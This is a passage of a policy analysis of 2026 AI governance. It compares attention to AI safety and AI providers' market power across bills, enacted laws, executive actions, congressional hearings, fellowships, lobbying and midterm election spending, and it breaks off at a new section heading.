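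### Sorting documents by their main aim

A document can mention a risk in passing, so it also helps to classify documents by their main aim. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) sorts 883 AGORA documents from American federal, state and local government into five categories by dominant aim: antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil and human rights, and safety and security.

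Each aim has its own scoring sheet. The sheets contain 31 items in all and were revised after interviews with 24 experts. The safety sheet, for example, gives a quarter of its weight to testing requirements and a tenth to whistleblower protection. The antitrust sheet gives most weight to market concentration.

The team's own classifier uses an embedding model, which turns text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The team cut each document into overlapping chunks of 200 words and compared every chunk with each item on the scoring sheets using cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), where a and b are the two lists of numbers. This value approaches 1 as the two texts get closer in meaning. The classifier keeps the best-matching chunk for each item, combines the items into a score for each aim, and assigns the document to the aim with the highest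 score. For comparison, the team also had two commercial language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, score the documents directly using the same scoring sheets.

The three classifiers put nine, seven and four of the 883 documents under antitrust (about 1.0%, 0.8% and 0.5%). Even the highest figure may overstate attention to AI providers because the antitrust sheet also covers AI that reduces competition in other industries, such as software that helps landlords coordinate rents.

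The classifiers disagreed much more about how to separate safety from national security, because both scoring sheets include cybersecurity. That makes their agreement on antitrust more convincing, though all three used the same definitions. The team's classifier also put 73 of 91 example policies under the expected aim, but this test favors the classifier because the researchers had used those policies to develop the scoring sheets.

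Sorting bills and laws by their main aim hides competition measures inside broader laws. A bill with ten pages on safety tests and three on cloud contracts will probably count as a safety bill. The scores are also hard to interpret. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which was written to restrain dominant platforms, scored 50.3 out of 100 for antitrust, only one point more than the AI part of an American defence act, which scored 49.3. Only the order of the scores within each document separates the two, as the defence act scored higher for national security, at 60.2.

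### What the archive leaves out

AGORA's compilers exclude most of the law that governs monopolies. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, the archive covers texts that "directly and substantively" address AI, and generally omits laws older than modern machine learning even if they apply to it. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans monopolisation and cartels, and the Clayton Act of 1914 restricts mergers. The archive leaves out both because they don't mention AI, although the Justice Department can use them against an AI company.

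Carvão and colleagues deliberately drew on such general laws when they developed their scoring sheets. They asked experts to name influential policies, whether or not these concerned AI. Their ten model policies for antitrust include the Clayton Act, the Digital Markets Act and a British digital competition law, none of which is primarily about AI.

The omission can be misleading, as in the case of finance. In a survey of 272 experts, the median respondent rated finance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks, yet Hung and colleagues found that only 93 of the 684 federal documents mention it. American banks already face extensive regulation, most of which doesn't specifically address AI. A low count in an area with strong general laws is therefore weak evidence of neglect.

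Leaving out general law affects the archive's coverage of safety less than its coverage of market power. The archive also omits negligence and product liability law, which people can use to sue over a harmful AI system, but mostly after someone has been hurt. Legislators who want the government to stop a merger can ask officials to use the Clayton Act, but no older American statute makes a developer test a general-purpose model before release, so legislators who want such tests have to write a new AI law.

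In January 2026, the Democratic senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal wrote to the FTC and the Justice Department, urging them to review hiring-and-licensing deals such as Nvidia's with Groq as they would ordinary mergers. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had announced an investigation of such hiring earlier that month. The letter took senators and their staff time to produce and could affect deals worth billions of dollars, but a count of AI bills would not include it.

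Existing law may still be inadequate. *AI Acquihires Under Fire*, a law firm analysis on Mondaq, found little public guidance or litigation on these hiring deals and called it doubtful that closer scrutiny would lead to enforcement. If courts decide that the deals fall outside merger law, Congress would need to change the law to cover them, and the shortage of new bills would then be a gap.

Supporters and opponents of new competition law can both cite cases that agencies have already brought. In June 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, and more than 30 other groups argued that cases such as those against Google prove that current law works. Supporters of new law can reply that these cases took years, during which the companies kept most of their advantages.

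### Competition bills

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would do more than any other American bill to restrain large technology firms. It would stop the biggest online platforms from favouring their own products, using other businesses' private data to compete with them, or locking users into default settings. The House Judiciary Committee approved a version 24 to 20 in 2021, and the Senate committee approved a similar bill with bipartisan support in 2022. Neither became law, and the Senate committee never took up the 2023 version, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026). Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, reintroduced the bill in June 2026.

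Legislators have worked on the bill for years, and industry has strongly opposed it each time, so the issue doesn't seem neglected. But the bill would hardly count as an AI measure in AGORA's terms, because it is about online platforms.

The bill would affect AI mainly through distribution. Enforcers could use it to challenge Google if the company made its own assistant the default on phones and kept rival assistants from using the same features. But according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices*, the bill covers only platforms with average annual revenue of at least $175 billion and a very large American audience. OpenAI and Anthropic earn too little to qualify. A cloud service used mostly by businesses might not meet the audience test even if its owner earned enough. The bill also doesn't authorise officials to dictate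 AI development, so it wouldn't address most of the FTC staff's concerns about cloud partnerships.

A narrower bill, the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act, would use the Pentagon's buying power to keep the AI and cloud market open. It would apply to AI and cloud companies that make at least $50 million a year from the Pentagon. The Pentagon would have to award their contracts competitively, keep exclusive rights to government data and consider using several clouds at once. It would also have to publish a report every four years on market power in AI. *Warren, Schmitt Renew Bipartisan Fight for More Competition* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, notes that the Pentagon had already awarded $9 billion in cloud contracts to Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon.

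Warren and the Republican senator Eric Schmitt first introduced the bill on AI suppliers in December 2024, and it died when that Congress ended a few weeks later. They reintroduced it in May 2025, and it will die again in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Two of the small groups that foundations paid to work on monopoly have endorsed it, the Open Markets Institute directly and the Economic Security Project through its political arm.

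The most far-reaching American proposal addresses both safety and market power. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a progressive Democrat, wants AI companies to obtain federal charters, as banks do. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that her framework would also separate AI from the large technology platforms and give unions and public-interest representatives seats on company boards. Saxena's *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (2026) adds that companies would face safety testing. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Under a similar split, Google would presumably have to choose between renting out computing capacity and building its own models.

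Jayapal published the framework weeks before the end of the current Congress, so any progress will have to come in the next one. Under the counting rule used here, the framework is mixed because it covers both safety and antitrust. A classifier that allows one aim per document would have to label it as one or the other.

Another proposal shows why searching for the word "antitrust" can mislead. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists a Senate bill, introduced in July, on how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models. The Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks sponsored it, and five Republicans and four Democrats co-sponsored the House version. The bill's purpose is to deal with safety risks, and it would not reduce a dominant provider's power.

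State legislators have made more progress with competition laws about software. In 2025 California passed a law against using shared pricing algorithms to restrain trade, and New York banned landlords from using software to coordinate rents. Both laws target businesses that use algorithms to avoid competing on price, so they would not help a startup that can't get AI chips or a business that can't leave its cloud provider.

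### Safety bills in Congress

There have been more safety proposals in 2026, and some are much more drastic. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

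Less drastic measures have support from both parties. A July bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). A September bill would make the FTC enforce disclosure rules for some AI companies (Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026)). The FTC is a competition agency, but the work this bill would add is not about competition.

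Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would create a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm) and let the federal government block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would also override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, the bill could add one federal safety law while cancelling several state ones, and a count of new provisions would miss the cancelled laws.

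Press coverage of these proposals doesn't give a reliable ratio of safety bills to competition bills, because reporters choose the most striking ones. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) mentions dozens of bills. Some stand little chance of passing before this Congress ends. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have introduced a wide-ranging AI bill in the House that would have to pass through several committees. PYMNTS (2026) called it a placeholder until the new Congress meets in January.

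### Laws in force

Enacted laws are a better test of priorities than bills because legislators had to agree on the text and give someone the job of enforcing it. Four safety laws and two digital competition laws matter most to AI providers:

| Law | Companies covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
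| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California and New York, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model rules | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful | Document the model, and for the most powerful, test for and reduce serious risks and report incidents |
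| EU Digital Markets Act | Large platforms that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers | Don't favour one's own services or block users from switching, and let business users have their data |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | Firms with lasting market power and a strategic position in a digital activity | Follow conduct rules that the CMA writes for each firm |

The American state laws rely mostly on disclosure. A developer must publish its own plan for handling severe risks and can be fined for breaking it, but the developer decides much of the plan's content. The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). An auditor may find that a company skipped tests it had promised, which an outsider could not learn from the published plan.

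The EU AI Act gives officials more power over the model itself. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, The Next Web reported. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and needs stricter oversight, if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The maximum fines differ widely. New York could fine a company with worldwide annual revenue of $50 billion up to $1 million for a first violation, and California could fine it up to $1 million for each violation. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models allow fines of up to 3% of revenue, or $1.5 billion for the same company. The Digital Markets Act and the British law both allow up to 10%, or $5 billion, and the Digital Markets Act allows up to 20% for repeat offences. Judging by fines alone, European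 legislators have taken market power at least as seriously as AI safety.

Neither of the two European competition laws is mainly about AI providers, however. The Digital Markets Act applies to listed services, including search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, and has no separate category for AI models. The usual tests for gatekeeper status require at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU, and very high turnover or market value. A company that sells a leading model through other firms' products might meet neither user threshold. When the Commission opened its 2025 inquiries, it had not designated any cloud service as a gatekeeper.

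In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) used Britain's digital competition law to give Google "strategic market status" in search. The designation covers the AI summaries that appear with search results but not Google's separate Gemini assistant. The CMA can therefore write rules for AI that Google adds to search, where it was already dominant, but would need to extend the designation to regulate Gemini in the same way.

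California's SB 53 is about safety except for one small part, which sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. If the state pays for the cluster, researchers and startups might depend less on Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Any count that gives each law one label will miss this possible effect on market power.

The balance in enacted law thus depends on whether one counts only laws written for AI or also general laws that apply to AI companies. Three states have passed laws on the safety of frontier models, while no American statute directly addresses the market power of AI providers. But under general antitrust law, an American court that finds an illegal monopoly can order a company to change its contracts or sell part of its business. None of the state safety laws allows either remedy.

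### Attention that neither label captures

The US government's strongest interventions in the AI market in 2026 came from the executive branch. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly avoided creating a licence. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

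*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argued that the result works like a licensing system. A developer that has seen the government remove a competitor's models has a strong reason to cooperate with a voluntary review. The public can't easily judge how the reviews work because, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

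These actions overlap with safety because officials may find dangerous capabilities before release. They also determine which companies can sell their best products, which could affect competition. But their legal basis is national security, and they mainly give the government more control over AI companies. The order would count as one document in AGORA. The request to OpenAI would probably not appear, although it affected a major product.

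On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on whether to restrict data centres, a different part of the supply chain. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), citing CNBC's count, reported that voters sided against the data centres in nearly every case. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents were worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution, as Capital B reported, so neither AI safety nor provider market power was their main reason for voting.

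Their votes could still affect both. Fewer data centres would mean less capacity for training and running models, and companies that had already built theirs might gain an advantage over newcomers. The effect will be small if developers build elsewhere. AGORA is poorly suited to tracking this conflict because its staff collect state and local documents only as they come across them, and a planning rule about noise or water may never mention AI. Of the 684 federal documents, 38 mention environmental harm from AI and two describe detailed measures against it.

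Many other bills concern the everyday use of AI. *Ed Markey's AI accountability bills take on Big Tech* (Stan, 2026) describes the Massachusetts senator's proposals on data centres, biased algorithms, chatbots and workplace surveillance. They target large technology companies, but mostly for how their products affect workers and the public. *Congress's AI bill pile-up* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in a single week in July, members of Congress introduced bills to use AI against childhood cancer and tax fraud, and others to restrict chatbots and deepfakes. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), compiled in June, includes bills on fraudulent advertising and AI-generated images of child abuse. Most of these bills don't fit into a division between safety and market power.

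## How the legislative agenda is set

Congress has time for only a few of the AI bills its members introduce. The American Action Forum, a think tank, counts at least 99 in the current Congress, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an article from the news division of the government watchdog POGO. Agenda-setting is the process that determines which of the problems behind these bills come up for decision.

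The political scientist John Kingdon set out the best-known model of this process in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. The model has three "streams" that develop largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to believe they should act on a condition, often because of a disaster or a worrying statistic. In the policy stream, specialists revise proposals for years until they look workable and affordable. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and pressure from organised groups, which change what legislators can gain by acting. When the three streams meet, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly, and someone with a ready proposal can attach it to the problem.

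The American Innovation and Choice Online Act stalled because one stream was missing. By 2022, the bill addressed a widely accepted problem, had a finished text and had won votes from both parties in committee. Senate leaders never scheduled a final vote, and the window closed when that Congress ended.

Kingdon's model is better at explaining laws afterwards than at predicting them, since a researcher can nearly always find some event that seems to have opened the policy window. It is still useful for sorting the ways people try to influence Congress. Hearings and sudden events mostly define problems, advisers write proposals, campaign money is meant to change the politics, and lobbyists work on all three.

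### Hearings

A committee chair uses a hearing to tell colleagues and the press that a problem deserves attention, and witnesses can describe the problem in their own terms. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six "Oversight of AI" hearings that the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings produced about 15 hours of testimony. The first three covered general rules and legislation, and the others covered journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders.

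Leach writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and at one point puts the industry's share at ten of sixteen. The paper's own appendix lists 21 witnesses, and its labels give a more mixed picture:

| Label in the appendix | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Former industry staff, or researchers with an industry tie | 5 |
| No technology industry label | 8 |

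The industry's share was therefore 38% by a strict count and 62% by a loose one. The appendix matches the witness lists for the first and third hearings in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) and *Transcript* (Miller, 2023). The loose count includes William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, who both testified as critics. Three of the eight witnesses in the strict count ran small companies that make or detect synthetic media. Large companies were most prominent at the first three hearings, where five of the nine witnesses came from OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft.

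Leach coded passages of testimony, one to six lines long and mostly about three, for recurring assumptions about AI, then grouped the passages into themes. Three stood out as themes that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up.

The first theme was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that AI might one day help cure cancer, but said current systems could not. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. The second theme was that AI is inevitable. Blumenthal said of proposals to pause development, "I don't think it's going to happen." The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies advance American values and that strict regulation would follow the Chinese model. Senator Chris Coons wanted to promote AI that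 strengthens open markets and democracy because China was building AI to reinforce Communist Party rule.

These examples show that senators and executives talked about AI in similar ways, but not who influenced whom. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive's remark that the AI genie was out of the bottle, then quotes Senator Cory Booker using "the same metaphor". But Booker said it at the first hearing, in May 2023, and the executive at the third, in September. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor whom the appendix does not label as industry.

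Leach is also critical of the industry from the start. He chose theories about hidden power to guide the coding, looked specifically for industry-dominated ideas of the public interest, and treats much of what companies promise as hype. He illustrates the themes with representative quotations but gives no counts, so readers can't tell whether inevitability came up ten times or a hundred.

Competition came up in at least three of the six hearings but was not the main topic of any. At the first hearing, Booker told Altman he was worried about how few companies controlled so much, and the psychologist Gary Marcus warned that a small number of companies could shape what people believe. At the second, Senator Josh Hawley questioned witnesses, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, about Big Tech's role in smaller AI developers, according to his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles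 For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *Oversight of AI* (2023), a summary of the third hearing by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group, puts competition near the end of a list of subjects that starts with oversight and accountability. The hearing on journalism also touched on bargaining power, because publishers wanted AI companies to pay for their articles.

In spring 2025 the House antitrust subcommittee held a hearing on market power in AI, to examine "trends in innovation and competition". One witness, Coniglio of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, criticised three competition policy frameworks for dealing with AI (*Testimony Before the House Judiciary Committee*, 2025). The foundation has since argued that existing antitrust law works. A hearing on market power can therefore also give a platform to opponents of new law.

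Witnesses also change their message. In May 2023 Altman suggested that the government license powerful models. Two years later, he and executives from Microsoft, AMD and the cloud firm CoreWeave urged the Senate Commerce Committee to take a hands-off approach, Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript*. By then Republicans controlled Congress and the White House, and the committee had called its hearing "Winning the AI Race".

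### Advisers and fellowships

Kingdon distinguished the visible people who decide which problems get attention, such as presidents, committee chairs and journalists, from the less visible specialists who draft the policy options. Policy fellowships put people in the second group. An outside organisation pays an expert to work in a congressional office for about a year. The aide who handles AI in a typical office also handles several other subjects, so a single fellow may do much of the office's drafting on AI.

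The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, runs the best-known fellowship programme funded by AI safety donors. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, provided about $3 million for Horizon's first fellows. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that this network could shift Congress's attention towards distant catastrophes and away from rules that would restrain AI companies now, including companies with ties to the same donors.

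Open Philanthropy and Horizon denied that the fellowship promoted particular policies. Horizon chooses the fellows, and each office decides whether to host one. This makes influence hard to prove, because a senator who already worries about AI risk is more likely to want a fellow who studies it, and would perhaps have sponsored the same bill anyway. Politico documented where the fellows worked and who paid them, but did not show that any bill changed as a result.

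AI companies have also paid for advisers through an intermediary, much as Open Philanthropy has through Horizon. In December 2023 Politico reported that the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has placed scientists in Congress since the 1970s, had sent six AI fellows to Senate offices with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia.

Anti-monopoly groups have had more success when Congress hired their people. Lina Khan worked at the Open Markets Institute before she joined the staff of the House antitrust subcommittee, which investigated Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google in 2019 and 2020. A fellow from TechCongress, which several foundations support, also worked on the investigation. The subcommittee's report recommended rules against self-preferencing, and the 2021 platform bill included them. There is no public account of a safety fellow's work leading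 as clearly from a report to a bill. But the investigation was about online platforms, and no comparable group of advisers has worked on the supply of AI chips and computing.

The people in these channels overlap. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which keeps the AGORA archive, started in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Helen Toner, the center's director of strategy, testified at the last hearing Leach studied, and her written testimony appears with Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*. A donor can therefore fund both the research that defines a problem and a witness who presents it to senators.

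### Lobbying

Companies and groups that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. The latest Meta figure below comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Amazon's comes from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and Nvidia's from Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). The other four come from Financial Times reporting summarised in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

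| Company | Federal lobbying | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | July–September 2026 |
| Amazon | $4.4 million | January–March 2026 |
| Google | About $6.5 million | January–June 2026 |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | January–June 2026 |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | January–June 2026 |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | January–June 2026 |
| Nvidia | $1.4 million | October–December 2025 |

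The rows cover different periods, so they need converting to quarterly spending before they can be compared. Google spent about $3.3 million a quarter on lobbying, Anthropic $1.8 million and OpenAI $1.1 million. Spending is growing fastest at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending from a year earlier, and it passed Nvidia in the second quarter, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years.

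According to POGO, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. That implies about $4.7 million in the third quarter of 2025, but Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and later Axios reports give figures for the three companies that add up to only $3.8 million. POGO may have counted outside lobbying firms' fees twice by adding them to totals that already include them. If so, the growth rate is more reliable than the $7.5 million figure.

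Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, according to the campaign group Issue One. That is about three lobbyists for every five members of Congress.

The filings rarely show how much a company spent on any one issue. A company reports a single total for the quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and separately lists the subjects and bills its lobbyists discussed. AI has no subject code, and antitrust shares one with labour and workplace issues. The largest firms lobby on AI, content moderation, digital taxes, trade, privacy, online safety and copyright, among other things. Meta's third-quarter filing could look the same whether its lobbyists spent a tenth of their time on AI (about $590,000) or half (nearly $3 million).

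Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Because lobbying filings don't break down payments by issue, this total probably includes money for other subjects that the same lobbyists handled, and it can't be divided between safety and market power.

The subject lists are a better guide to what companies want. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). However, an AI laboratory that lists antitrust as a subject may want an exemption from antitrust law.

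These counts leave out safety and anti-monopoly groups. Most are charities, and tax law limits how much they can lobby. A charity that chooses the tax authority's spending test may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, however large it is. Six charities at that limit would together spend about as much in a year as Meta spent in three months. An organisation whose own staff lobby can spend up to $16,000 a quarter on lobbying without registering, so some of the smallest efforts do not appear in the register.

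Advocacy nonprofits that aren't charities face no such cap. In February 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, announced a gift of $20 million to one of them, Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules. That is nearly twice what the Anti-Monopoly Fund spent on its whole field in about three years. The gift contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, the head of an AI safety campaign group, who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". However, Anthropic's view of good regulation may also suit its business.

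### Election spending

AI companies and their executives put far more money into the 2026 midterm elections than into lobbying. Most of the election money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the method to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily against the industry's critics in 2024 and supported friendly candidates from both parties.

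| Network | Main backers | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state AI laws |
| Public First | Anthropic, through a related nonprofit, and Dario Amodei | Stronger safeguards, and no block on state laws without adequate federal ones |
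| Meta's committees | Meta | The defeat of state AI bills that Meta considers onerous |

Published totals vary widely because they measure different things. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives the latest spending figure, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The two largest networks told CNBC that they had raised more than $200 million, according to a July article republished by Representative Lieu's office (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. Money not spent on those 68 seats could have gone to state elections, general advertising, overheads or savings. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank.

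Meta concentrated its political spending on the states. It gave $45 million to one committee and was putting $65 million into two others, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). A count of spending on federal races leaves out this money, even though states have passed most of the American laws on frontier AI safety.

The AI committees' $79 million was only about 2% of the nearly $4 billion that outside groups spent on House and Senate primaries and general elections in 2026, based on figures in PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026).

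More than a quarter of the AI money went into one Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores as a warning to other legislators, and Public First spent about $15 million in support. (Sledge puts the total for both slightly lower, at $21.3 million.) Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and wanted safety rules.

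After that race the networks became cautious. Sledge found that, up to late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. But two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican who lost the South Carolina Senate race to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examined AI and cryptocurrency committees, which together spent $250 million, and found that most of their money in competitive races supported losing candidates. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

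Many of the advertisements had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting back against Donald Trump's MAGA movement, and another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Voters who saw these videos would have learned nothing about safety or monopoly. The super PACs were trying to win the gratitude of future legislators, which could affect the politics stream without changing anyone's view of the problem.

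No large committee appears to have campaigned on the market power of AI providers, though individual candidates may well have attacked Big Tech. The three AI networks don't include market power among their declared aims. PaidForPolitics labels some of the biggest spenders in the general election by issue, and the labels among its top groups are for cryptocurrency, energy and climate, and guns.

The sources of the money help explain the gap. White told WYSU (2026) that the fight between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Like the foundation donors who hold AI shares, the networks' backers have a financial reason to avoid a campaign against AI providers' market power, whatever they think of safety rules. A smaller rival might want such a campaign, but it would have less money for one and might depend on the same providers for computing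 power.

The election's result may matter more than the money. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races and that Democrats won control of Congress. In January they will choose new committee chairs, who decide which bills get a hearing. Kingdon found that a change of party control was one of the most common ways for a policy window to open. This change could help either concern, since Democrats have sponsored both safety bills and competition bills.

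### Jacob Coxon's resignation

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that makes people treat a condition as a problem. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, posted a resignation letter on X. Coxon wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*).

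Anthropic's response made the letter harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The post passed 100 million views within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that by 12 September three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate had backed the same bill, and credited the letter with achieving what a decade of hearings and forums had not.

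Under Kingdon's model, the letter probably only brought forward an agreement that other people had prepared. Senators could hardly have agreed on a text within four days if nobody had been working on proposals beforehand. The politics were also favourable, with an election eight weeks away and voters already angry about data centres. Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever had left leading AI companies earlier, and Hinton and Leike publicly warned about safety when they left, but this did not have the same effect on Congress. Three senators are far short of a majority, and the bill has not become law.

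The letter drew attention only to safety. Coxon accused the companies of recklessness but did not ask Congress to deal with their market power. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, announced the same month, drew far fewer than 100 million views. Few people will share a post about a merger whose harm, if it comes, will be technical and gradual. A warning that everyone could die is easier to grasp, and this one came from someone who had given up a job to make it.

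Focusing events can also draw attention to market power. In October 2025 a failure at Amazon's cloud business took down banks, games and messaging services for hours, and Senator Elizabeth Warren responded by calling to break up Big Tech. Warren had already proposed a bill on Pentagon cloud and AI contracts, but Congress still has not passed it. Amazon restored its services within about a day, which gave legislators little time to act while the public was paying attention.

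### Which channels have the best evidence

The evidence is strongest for focusing events. In the Coxon case, the order of events is clear, they were only a few days apart, and anyone can verify what the senators did. But this is one case, and the claim that the letter caused the agreement comes from press coverage.

The full public record of what witnesses and senators said at hearings supports the claim that general concerns about AI got more time than competition did. It gives much weaker support to the claim that industry taught senators how to think about AI, as Booker's genie remark shows.

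Election spending ranks third. The sums are among the best documented in American politics, but there is little sign that they have changed the agenda so far. The clearest documented effect is on the spending itself, as public hostility to AI has pushed the political committees out of competitive races. Better evidence will come in 2027, when the winners start voting on AI bills.

Even the amount of lobbying on each issue is unknown. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, followed 98 policy issues in Washington and found little relation between a side's resources and whether it won. It also found that much lobbying aims to keep things as they are. A lobbyist who persuades a chair not to hold a hearing on cloud contracts leaves no bill or transcript, so this ranking could understate lobbying's influence.

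The evidence is weakest for fellowships. Reporters have established who paid for the fellows and where they worked, but nobody has compared offices that hosted fellows with similar offices that did not. A researcher could do so using bills and hearing transcripts from before and after each placement, if enough offices had similar records on AI beforehand.

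## Does attention to catastrophic risk crowd out attention to market power?

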